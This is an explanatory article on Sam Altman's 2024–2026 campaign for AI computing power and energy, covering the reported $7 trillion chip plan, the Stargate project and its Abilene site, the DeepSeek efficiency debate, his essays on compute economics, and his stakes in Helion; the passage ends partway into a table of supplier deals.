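# Sam Altman's campaign for more AI computing power and energy, 2024 to 2026

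## The 2024 chip plan reported at up to $7 trillion

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit developing AI for the common good. By June 2026, it was valued at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Since early 2024 Altman has argued publicly that the supply of computing power, and of the electricity to run it, limits how far AI can go and how many people benefit from it. Three sums have accompanied that argument: a reported $7 trillion for chip factories in February 2024, $500 billion for the Stargate company in January 2025, and $1.4 trillion of commitments later that year. They are not stages of one budget. People discussed the $7 trillion in private meetings, but no one had signed a commitment to provide it.

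### Compute, chips and gigawatts

Compute is the computing power that AI companies use to train and run their models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games and do many simple multiplications at once. To train a model, a developer feeds text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model for users. In his September 2025 essay *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman justifies new data centres by the need for inference to meet demand and training to keep improving the models.

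Larger models need more chips because the compute required for training grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, so making both the model and the text ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute. Training a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 4,700 years to do this, so finishing in 90 days would require about 19,000 such chips. Inference takes less compute per token, around two operations per parameter, but it recurs with every question users ask.

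The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chip counts are a poor measure because each generation of chips can do more computation than the last, while a building's power connection changes slowly and can take years to get. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1 GW can power about 700,000 chips. A company may have announced a gigawatt, signed a contract for it, or have it in operation, and press coverage often fails to distinguish between these stages.

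### Altman's case for more compute

Altman began with energy, saying on 16 January 2024, at a Bloomberg event beside the World Economic Forum in Davos, that AI would consume far more power than people had expected. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," he said, as Reuters quoted him. He named nuclear fusion and much cheaper solar power with storage as possible breakthroughs, though in the fuller quotation in Fortune (2024) he also left open "something at massive scale" of another kind. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) reported that he wanted more investment in technologies that do not burn carbon.

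That headline points to a weakness in the claim. If nobody knows how much energy AI will need, it is unclear whether it needs a breakthrough or just a lot of ordinary power stations and transmission lines.

In March he made the economic side of his case on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said in the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. He contrasted compute with phone chips. Perhaps six billion people have a phone and replace it every two years, so the world buys about three billion phone chips a year, and making 30 billion would not sell ten times as many phones. Altman thinks intelligence is more like energy, because the amount people use depends on the price. He would save it for trying to cure cancer if the price were high, but would also have it read his email all day if the price were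 low. He called energy the hardest part of supplying enough compute, and said data centres, the supply chain and chip fabrication were hard too.

This account of demand is plausible, but Altman did not estimate how much use would grow as the price of compute fell, and an investor would need that estimate. If the price halves and use doubles, sellers' revenue stays the same. Factories on a new scale pay for themselves only if use grows much faster than the price falls.

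By the autumn Altman was arguing for more compute on grounds of fairness. His essay of 23 September, *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), predicted that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days" and bring shared prosperity, provided that compute became cheap. Without enough infrastructure, he wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), AI would be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought this buried passage was the essay's real substance. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, in notes also titled *The Intelligence Age*, highlighted Altman's line that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", and took this to mean that the leading models will keep needing bigger and more expensive supercomputers.

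The two reasons for building are better models and wider access, and the second is more open to dispute. Fast Company Middle East objected that AI seemed more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few people with the resources and skills to apply it, however much infrastructure is built. That seems right up to a point. Scarce compute goes to the highest bidder, and more of it would lower the price. But a lower price would not determine who owns the data centres or who decides what the models may do. The remark about wars did not specify who would fight whom.

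### What the Wall Street Journal reported

The chip plan became public in February 2024, between the Davos event and the Fridman interview, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's capacity to build chips and to power AI. In the article's opening paragraphs, which appear in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*, "people familiar with the matter" said that the project would cost several trillion dollars. Only one of them said that it could require raising as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion.

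The money would mostly go into factories. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would join to build chip foundries, and OpenAI would be a customer. Having a customer matters commercially because a foundry costs billions before it sells anything, and its owners want to know that someone will buy its chips. The motive was the shortage of GPUs, which Altman had often complained about. Until then, the effort had been put at billions of dollars, according to ETCentric's *Sam Altman Is Reportedly Seeking ‘Trillions’ to Fund AI Chips* (2024).

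Worldwide chip sales were $527 billion in 2023, and sales of chipmaking machinery were about $100 billion. Fortune (2024) put $7 trillion at 13 times 2023 chip sales and more than the US federal budget. The Journal said the industry expected annual chip sales to reach $1 trillion by 2030. Even at that level, $7 trillion would equal seven years of sales.

Sam Lessin, an investor and early Facebook executive, criticized the plan in a post on X titled "The Era of Absurdist Capitalism". He wrote that when someone seeks trillions "you have to question what has happened to society/our system".

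When Fridman said that Altman had tweeted about needing $7 trillion, Altman replied that he had not, and that he had never said he was raising such a sum. Fridman reminded him of a joke he had made about perhaps needing $8 trillion. "I meme once there's misinformation out in the world," Altman said. He then said that the world should invest heavily in making a lot more compute. In that exchange he did not say whether he had held talks with the Emirates or anyone else, so he did not dispute the Journal's central claim.

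The February plan was to manufacture chips, but by late 2024 the proposal in circulation was much smaller and was for data centres to house them. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI had pitched the White House on data centres of 5 GW each. A site of that size would draw the output of about five large reactors and, on the assumption above, run about 3.5 million chips, which other companies would have to make. No capacity had been contracted or was operating under these proposals, which led towards the Stargate company of January 2025.

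OpenAI later got its own custom inference chip, Jalapeño. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, presented the chip's first measured results in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*. On a public benchmark, Jalapeño handled more work per kilowatt at its peak than the commercial systems in the comparison. Designing a chip costs far less than building a foundry, but it doesn't add any foundries. Jalapeño does save electricity, which Altman had called the hardest part.

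### The compute overhang objection

In February 2023, a year before the chip plan surfaced, Altman published a safety argument that seems to count against it. His post on OpenAI's website, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, discussed when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and how fast the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors might be. OpenAI defines AGI as systems broadly smarter than humans. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, partly because an early start probably meant "less of a compute overhang".

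A compute overhang is a stock of chips large enough for developers to scale up a new AI method immediately. Suppose researchers discover how to build AGI late, when chips are already cheap and plentiful. If each copy of the system needs 1,000 chips and its owner has ten million, the owner can run 10,000 copies in the first week, before anyone has studied weaker versions. If the discovery comes early, when a single system takes up most of the chips its owner can get, each further step has to wait for new hardware, and safety researchers can use that time to find out what goes wrong.

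The day after the Journal's story, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that if a shortage of chips is what will slow the takeoff, a programme to end the shortage would make the takeoff faster. It would also bring AGI closer, so people working on safety would have less time both before and during the takeoff. Cheaper compute, he wrote, speeds things up "without any necessary increase in understanding". Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise $7 trillion, but thought a small fraction would be enough to matter, since 1% would be $70 billion, compared with the roughly $100 billion chipmakers had spent on equipment the year before.

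Altman's best defence would be that the danger lies in unused capacity. If every new chip goes directly into training and serving current models, abilities rise as the chips arrive, developers find each fault at the scale where it first appears, and no spare capacity builds up that a later discovery could make dangerous. On this view, the risk comes from holding AI back for ten years while chips keep getting cheaper for other reasons. Specialised chips also reduce the danger a little, because hardware built for today's networks may run a very different design badly.

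This argument has some merit, but not enough. The owner of a chip that is busy answering ChatGPT questions can switch it to a new algorithm if the algorithm seems worth more. Constant use therefore removes the overhang only if progress keeps coming from scale, with no sudden improvement in method. OpenAI has moved towards expecting this kind of progress. The Decoder reported on a later post in which the company said that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic breakthrough and now saw a continuous process. If that is right, the overhang is less of a worry, including for Lovely, but this also weakens Altman's 2023 argument that the overhang was a reason to hurry.

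The plan's timing doesn't resolve the problem either, because the extra chips would have arrived at about the point where Altman wanted things to go slowly. Foundries take years to build, so factories funded in 2024 would have begun to add substantially to supply towards the end of the decade. Altman told Fridman he expected "quite capable systems" around that time.

Lovely's objection is therefore a strong charge of inconsistency but a much less certain prediction of disaster, because the prediction depends on a jump in AI methods that may never come. Lovely closed by saying he would like to hear if Altman had changed his mind. In the Fridman interview a month later, Altman said that a short timeline with a slow takeoff was still the safest option and the one he most wanted. He had called for much more compute a few minutes earlier, and he did not explain how he reconciled the two.

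A second defence is that safety research needs compute. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That year the company also promised a fifth of its compute to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work backed his account when speaking to Fortune (2024). More chips can help safety research only if managers allocate them to it, and OpenAI's managers apparently did not. The blogger Scott Alexander had expected something like this. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared Altman's post to a fine statement on climate change from ExxonMobil, full of promises about what the company would do once the threat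 became real.

### Altman's stakes in Helion and Oklo

Altman has invested in the energy sources he says AI needs. In 2021 he personally put $375 million into Helion Energy, a fusion company in Washington State that has since agreed to supply power to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer at the time. He has also invested in Oklo, which develops small fission reactors, and in the solar company Exowatt. The size of his Oklo stake is harder to establish, but an unsigned dossier, Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, credits him with an economic interest in about six million shares through an investment vehicle, AltC Sponsor.

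Altman invested in Helion more than two years before the Davos speech, which is at least as consistent with a sincere belief in fusion as with a sales pitch. Still, listeners could not always tell that he had a stake. When Fridman asked who would solve fusion, Altman said Helion was "doing the best work" and did not mention in that exchange that he was a large investor.

Deals between Helion and OpenAI raise sharper questions. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his startup holdings, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Business Today (2026). A new board set up an audit committee and tighter rules on conflicts of interest, but never published the details. The Journal also reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion for about 1.4% of the company.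 This would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation, and made a one-third stake worth more than $11 billion on paper.

Altman owns one third of Helion, as he confirmed under cross-examination on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's stake in Helion Energy draws scrutiny* (Bishop, 2026) reported that court disclosures valued the stake at about $1.65 billion as of late 2025. Helion expects to supply electricity to OpenAI's data centres, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Altman had left Helion's board in March, and he testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with the company. That is hard to reconcile with the Journal's account of the $500 million proposal, unless he made the proposal and then recused himself from the decision. Even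 a complete recusal would cover only OpenAI's decisions, not Altman's public statements about fusion.

Four days before that testimony, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about the Helion proposal. He asked for a briefing on the audit committee and for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, past and present, by 22 May. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether a Helion deal would be proper.

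A share sale would require OpenAI to disclose more information. In June 2026 OpenAI said that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has an interest. A confidential filing postpones that scrutiny because the company need not disclose the details immediately, as Fox Business explained in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. OpenAI was in no rush to sell shares, and The Decoder later relayed a New York Times report that it was leaning towards waiting until 2027.

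## Stargate and the dispute over whether AI needs so much compute, January to August 2025

Altman took his case for more compute to the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Trump announced a new company, the Stargate Project, with Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle beside him. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank co-signed, the company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately".

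SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, were to supply the first equity. SoftBank was responsible for the company's finances, with Son as chairman, and OpenAI was responsible for its operations. The two lead partners did not say how much each funder would put in or how much the company would borrow, and they were still working to "finalize definitive agreements". The $500 billion was a stated intention, and no contract for it had been published.

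Trump offered help with electricity, but the US government was not among the funders. "I'm gonna help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, according to the trade publication DCD, adding that developers could generate power at their own plants if they wanted. Gerut (2025) reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* that executive orders on energy would accompany the investment.

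### Whether the money existed

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, replied on X that the main investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured" (Fortune, 2025). Altman answered that Musk was wrong and surely knew it, and invited him to visit the first site, where work had already begun. In the same post, Altman suggested that Musk was putting his own companies ahead of the country (Fortune, 2025).

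Musk would not have learned anything about SoftBank's finances by visiting the site. The developer Crusoe had started building it in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, seven months before Stargate was announced. The Financial Times later reported that Stargate itself had no financial part in the site, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*.

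By July, Stargate had not completed a single data centre deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Oreskovic's *Is Stargate stuck at the starting gate?* (2025). SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about where to build, among other terms, and had sharply cut their near-term goals (*OpenAI and SoftBank’s $500 bln AI project struggles to gain traction*, 2025).

The Information published the fullest account in February 2026. Three people involved told it that the joint venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centres. According to The Decoder's summary, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, OpenAI then tried to build data centres itself, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects by a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly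 delayed by squabbles between partners* explained that OpenAI had wanted to own its sites because renting from cloud companies can cost more in the long run.

OpenAI ended up making separate deals with its partners. At the end of July 2025, it announced 4.5 GW of capacity with Oracle, and the two agreed to share cost overruns and savings. For a later site in Milam County, Texas, SoftBank would own the data centre, while OpenAI would control the design and sign a long lease.

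So Musk was largely right about the company that Trump announced, though he gave no source for his SoftBank figure and later reporting has not confirmed it. He was wrong if he meant that nothing would get built, because Oracle, property investors and banks financed Abilene without the joint venture. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) uses the name Stargate for OpenAI's whole "long-term effort", which had a goal of 10 GW. OpenAI had already signed contracts for more than that. The joint statement of January 2025 gave a dollar amount but no figure in gigawatts.

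### Abilene, the first site

OpenAI gets its computing power at Abilene through several other companies. Crusoe is constructing eight buildings there, funded by its $15 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment adviser Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, and JPMorgan supplied most of the debt, according to DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*. Oracle also buys the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and own a very large number of chips.

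The chips are Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Crusoe designed each building to hold up to 50,000 of them, or 400,000 across the site. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy that number for about $40 billion. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres by satellite, puts the capital cost of the whole site at only $31.2 billion. Neither figure is audited, and the gap between them suggests that outsiders know these costs only roughly.

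Electricity comes mainly from the Texas grid, which carries a lot of wind power. Crusoe also installed 360 megawatts (MW) of gas turbines on the site between December 2024 and January 2026, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Oracle has described the gas plant as backup, but Cleanview suspects that the turbines may first have been a main power source for training, until the full grid connection was ready. Training tolerates interruptions better than serving users does. "We're burning gas to run this data center," Altman said on a visit in 2025, but he hoped that Stargate would rely on many other sources in the long run (O'Brien 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

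The cooling water circulates through sealed pipes and does not evaporate. OpenAI estimates that the first fill takes about two Olympic swimming pools of water per building, and expects the finished cooling system to use about as much water a year as four average households. But closed-loop cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in a Texas summer, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

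At the White House, Ellison said ten data centres were already under construction in Texas. According to Crusoe's timeline, work had begun on two buildings at Abilene, and work on the other six began in March 2025. Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June, but Epoch AI estimates that no building was fully running at the end of August. Capacity then grew as follows.

| Date | Buildings operating | Power for computing equipment | Basis |
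|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |

The full site is often described as 1.2 GW, which includes cooling and everything else that draws power, while the 824 MW covers only the computing equipment. Crusoe had expected all eight buildings to have power by mid-2026, so the project ran some months late, though it was still very fast for its size.

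OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5, its newest model in April 2026, at Abilene. A week before that announcement, Oracle said two buildings were operating at the site, with a capacity of 200 MW. The training run therefore used at most about 100,000 chips there, a quarter of the planned number. OpenAI had by then dropped the idea of expanding the campus further, and Microsoft took over the adjoining project, with two more buildings and a 900 MW power plant.

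### DeepSeek and the efficiency objection

Six days after the White House event, Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value, a one-day record. The cause was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models V3 and R1 appeared to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the price. According to some estimates cited in Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025), R1 had cost 3% to 5% as much to develop as OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Investors wondered why anyone needed $500 billion of data centres if such models could be built so cheaply.

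The best-documented number is for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's full training at 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, a version of Nvidia's chips made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours, about 11 times as many, on better chips, and performed about as well as V3 or worse, according to the comparison in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). But the $5.576 million covers only chip rental for V3's training. It is less than the price of the 2,048 chips in the cluster, and it excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

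DeepSeek saved much of the compute by using a design called a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, divided into groups, and only about 37 billion of them are used for any one token. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If every parameter were used for every token, the total would be 18 times as large. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied existing scaling formulas to the design and predicted 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to what DeepSeek reported. Using more compute with the same design should still produce a better model.

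Altman replied on 28 January. He called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before", according to NDTV's *DeepSeek's R1 is an impressive model, says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He also predicted that the world would want "to use a LOT of AI". Futurism read this as an attempt to calm investors, who might well prefer DeepSeek's offer of a similar chatbot using far less compute.

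Altman had an obvious interest in arguing that AI needed more compute. DeepSeek's chief executive had no interest in helping him, but had said that money was no problem for his company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A company that has learned to do more with each chip still gains from having more chips. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so OpenAI could apply them to its much larger stock of chips.

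DeepSeek did more to weaken the idea that owning many chips protects a company from competition. Altman partly conceded this in March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He attributed DeepSeek's popularity mainly to its being free and showing users its reasoning, and said that all but the most advanced models would "commoditize pretty quickly". But he expected that supplying the cheapest and most abundant inference, through chips, data centres and energy, would be one lasting advantage.

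### Altman's "Three Observations"

Altman gave the argument a more formal shape in a short essay that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 February. *Three Observations* consists of three claims about the economics of AI, with some predictions attached:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly compute and data.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
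3. The "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential".

From the third he concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of spending, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion would add as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. Whether the larger increase is worthwhile depends on the value of the added intelligence.

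Suppose the first model produces $3 billion of value. If each further unit triples the value, the three models are worth $3 billion, $9 billion and $27 billion, and the third loses $73 billion. If each unit multiplies the value by ten, the models are worth $3 billion, $30 billion and $300 billion, and each model returns three times its cost. In a super-exponential pattern, the multiplier keeps growing. If it were ten and then 20, for example, the third model would be worth $600 billion, six times its cost.

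Altman's conclusion would therefore follow from a weaker claim than his third, a steady tenfold rise, but he gave no figures for either. His first two claims do refer to measurements, although the scaling laws most directly describe how well a model predicts text, and Altman himself made the step from that to "intelligence". For the second claim, he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His rule of a tenfold fall each year would give only about a 30-fold fall over 18 months.

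Altman wrote about AI's value to society, but builders of data centres have to repay their loans out of revenue. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year and most models become commodities, users will keep most of the benefit. That would be good for the world but could bankrupt the company that paid for the chips. *Three Observations* does not address this, though in it Altman worried about the balance of power between capital and labour and suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget".

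### Compute or better algorithms

Altman does not include algorithms in his list of resources. They figure only in the second observation, as one reason why costs fall. If better algorithms could replace compute, a developer might skip the $100 billion step and wait for a cheaper method.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that new methods replace compute less than the DeepSeek episode implied, because the gains from them depend on scale. Developers using the most compute have seen efficiency improve tens of thousands of times, while small developers' gains have been much closer to those from better hardware. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. An important idea can bring only a modest gain in a small experiment, so a shortage of chips may also make such ideas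 harder to discover.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this relationship. In effect, capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising quality further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases. If AI worked this way, Altman would be right that compute is the limit.

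The same paper, however, suggests another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. If compute stayed limited, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* similarly takes DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that models would go on improving if compute stopped growing. The available data are not enough to show which view is right, because all the frontier models of a given period use similar amounts of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress across many tests, assumes in its main method that gains are the same at every scale and leaves the possibility that they vary with scale to future work.

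OpenAI has since provided its own evidence that better software can get much more out of existing hardware. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (31 July 2026), Sarah Friar wrote that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models, cutting serving costs by 20%. The same budget can therefore serve 25% more work. Friar also wrote that changes to how the system retained its reasoning and managed context, with no change to the model itself, raised Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3%, using one-sixth as many output tokens.

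This is one benchmark, and engineers can tune a system to public tasks. Still, the score nearly tripled on a sixth of the output, which is more than most people would expect from a new generation of chips. That counts against any simple reading of the first observation, in which a higher score requires more resources. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have done without the large training run that produced Sol. The most I would conclude is that compute and algorithms mostly multiply each other's effects, and that nobody has shown that $500 billion's worth of compute is the right amount.

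### When cheaper AI raises demand

OpenAI might still need more data centres even if AI became more efficient. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this point about DeepSeek by citing the Jevons paradox, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup Deepseek rattles US tech sector* connected it with Altman's reply. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power.

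Whether the paradox applies depends on how much use grows when prices fall. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. If the compute behind each task fell by the same proportion, total demand for compute would rise only if customers ran more than five times as many tasks. Eight times as many tasks would require 60% more compute, while three times as many would require 40% less and leave some of OpenAI's chips idle.

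AI use is likely to rise sharply as prices fall, as long as cheaper AI keeps opening up new kinds of work. Software agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are the best current example. According to Friar, they produce 99.8% of weekly output tokens within OpenAI. Use would rise little if customers already had as much AI as they could use, or if something other than price limited them, such as the time needed to check results. Demand for data centres could also fall if small models on phones and laptops became good enough for everyday questions.

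Friar reported that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up for ChatGPT. That is evidence that use is growing, but not that people are responding to price, since those on a free or flat-rate plan pay nothing extra for another message.

### Whether AI's cost will approach the cost of energy

In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that the cost of AI would eventually converge with the cost of energy. He repeated the claim in June in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he tied it to the automation of data centre production, which would leave electricity as the main remaining cost. The claim extends the scarcity argument he had made in 2024.

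Chips and buildings cost far more than power at Abilene. Running 1.2 GW for a full year takes about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost around $530 million at an assumed five cents each. Epoch AI's figure for the capital cost, $31.2 billion, comes to $6.2 billion a year before interest when spread over an assumed five-year life. Electricity is therefore about 8% of the combined annual cost, or about 14% at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

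For electricity to make up half the total cost at five cents, the yearly cost of the equipment per unit of power drawn would have to fall about twelvefold. Automated construction would lower the cost of the buildings. But most of the money goes on chips, which come from a few very complex factories, and Altman's own attempt to get more of those factories built had produced no results by then. The claim also leaves out the costs of research, staff and training new models, which a company must recover from what it charges users.

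A lack of power can delay a project even when electricity is a small part of its cost. Chips worth billions of dollars earn nothing while a site waits for a grid connection, so developers are willing to pay extra to get electricity sooner. Crusoe's turbines at Abilene took 13 months to build, and at least three of the seven Stargate sites that Epoch AI surveyed in April 2026 were to have their own gas plants.

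## "Abundant Intelligence" and the $1.4 trillion of commitments, September to December 2025

Altman published *Abundant Intelligence* on 23 September 2025, the day he showed reporters around the Abilene site. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more data centre sites that day. Fortune (2025) reported that these sites brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and its planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. Altman argued in the essay for building far more.

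### The argument of the essay

Altman writes that use of AI has grown astonishingly and will keep growing because almost everyone will want more AI working for them. He says access to it will drive the economy and may eventually count as a fundamental human right. He argues that serving everyone takes far more compute. If AI stays on the path he expects, "maybe" 10 GW would be enough for it to work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on Earth. With too little compute, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He therefore wants a "factory" that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He expects this to take years and to require new methods in chips, power, construction and robotics.

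Altman had some evidence of demand. He told reporters in Texas that ChatGPT use had risen tenfold in 18 months (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*). The rest of his case is forecast and assumption, and he doesn't explain why either example needs 10 GW.

The tutoring example looks feasible on a rough calculation. At 700,000 chips per gigawatt, 10 GW would power about seven million chips. With an assumed 1.5 billion students, each chip would serve about 210 students, or about nine at a time if each student used it for an hour a day and use was spread evenly around the clock. No similar estimate is possible for cancer, because nobody knows how much computation a cure would take. Any treatment would also still need laboratory work and clinical trials.

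The choice is also less stark than Altman makes it. Cancer research might need a lot of compute for a few years, and the same data centres could then run the tutors. In 2025 OpenAI faced a more ordinary choice, between research and its products. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an October interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman said that when chips ran short, OpenAI almost always gave them to research first. He wanted more capacity partly to avoid such decisions.

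In the same interview, he said OpenAI would keep expanding if it had only its current model, but "would not be going this aggressive". The plan therefore depended on models that did not yet exist, and on the relationship between spending and intelligence, which he had described as logarithmic in February. Altman said OpenAI could see a year or two ahead, but outsiders could not check what it saw.

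In "Abundant Intelligence", Altman calls compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" but gives no financial figures and promises to explain the financing later in the year.

### A gigawatt a week

At a gigawatt a week, Altman's factory would add 52 GW of capacity a year, almost as much as the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. That works out to an average draw of about 55 GW. Data centres rarely draw their full capacity, so the added consumption would be lower, about 42 GW at 80% use.

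On 28 October Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion for roughly 30 GW, or $47 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 52 GW a year would cost $2.4 trillion. Altman hoped to cut the cost to around $20 billion per gigawatt, according to an Axios report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*. That would lower the annual cost to about $1 trillion, still roughly twice worldwide chip sales in 2023.

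Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, citing Reuters, noted that Altman did not explain how the cost would halve. It is also unclear what the cost includes. Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream* has him giving the $20 billion as the cost over the equipment's "five-year lifecycle", which could cover more than construction.

On the day of the essay, Altman told OpenAI employees in a Slack note that he had an even larger "audacious long-term goal" of 250 GW by 2033. The journalist Alex Heath revealed the goal, and Fortune (2025) relayed his report. At $50 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $12.5 trillion, according to *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* (Gardizy, 2025). 250 GW is about a third of peak US power consumption.

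OpenAI expected to end 2025 with about 2.4 GW of capacity running on Nvidia chips. To reach 250 GW eight years later, it would have to double its capacity every 14 months. Even at a gigawatt a week, the factory would take almost five years to produce that much, so it would have to reach full speed by about early 2029. Gardizy called the 250 GW figure aspirational. The Information, which published her newsletter, elsewhere judged the goal unlikely without quick success in nuclear fusion or putting AI servers in space.

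### The supplier deals

OpenAI made six large deals with suppliers in the second half of 2025. The table gives the terms as first announced, some of which changed in 2026.

| Supplier | Size | Term | Who pays whom | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
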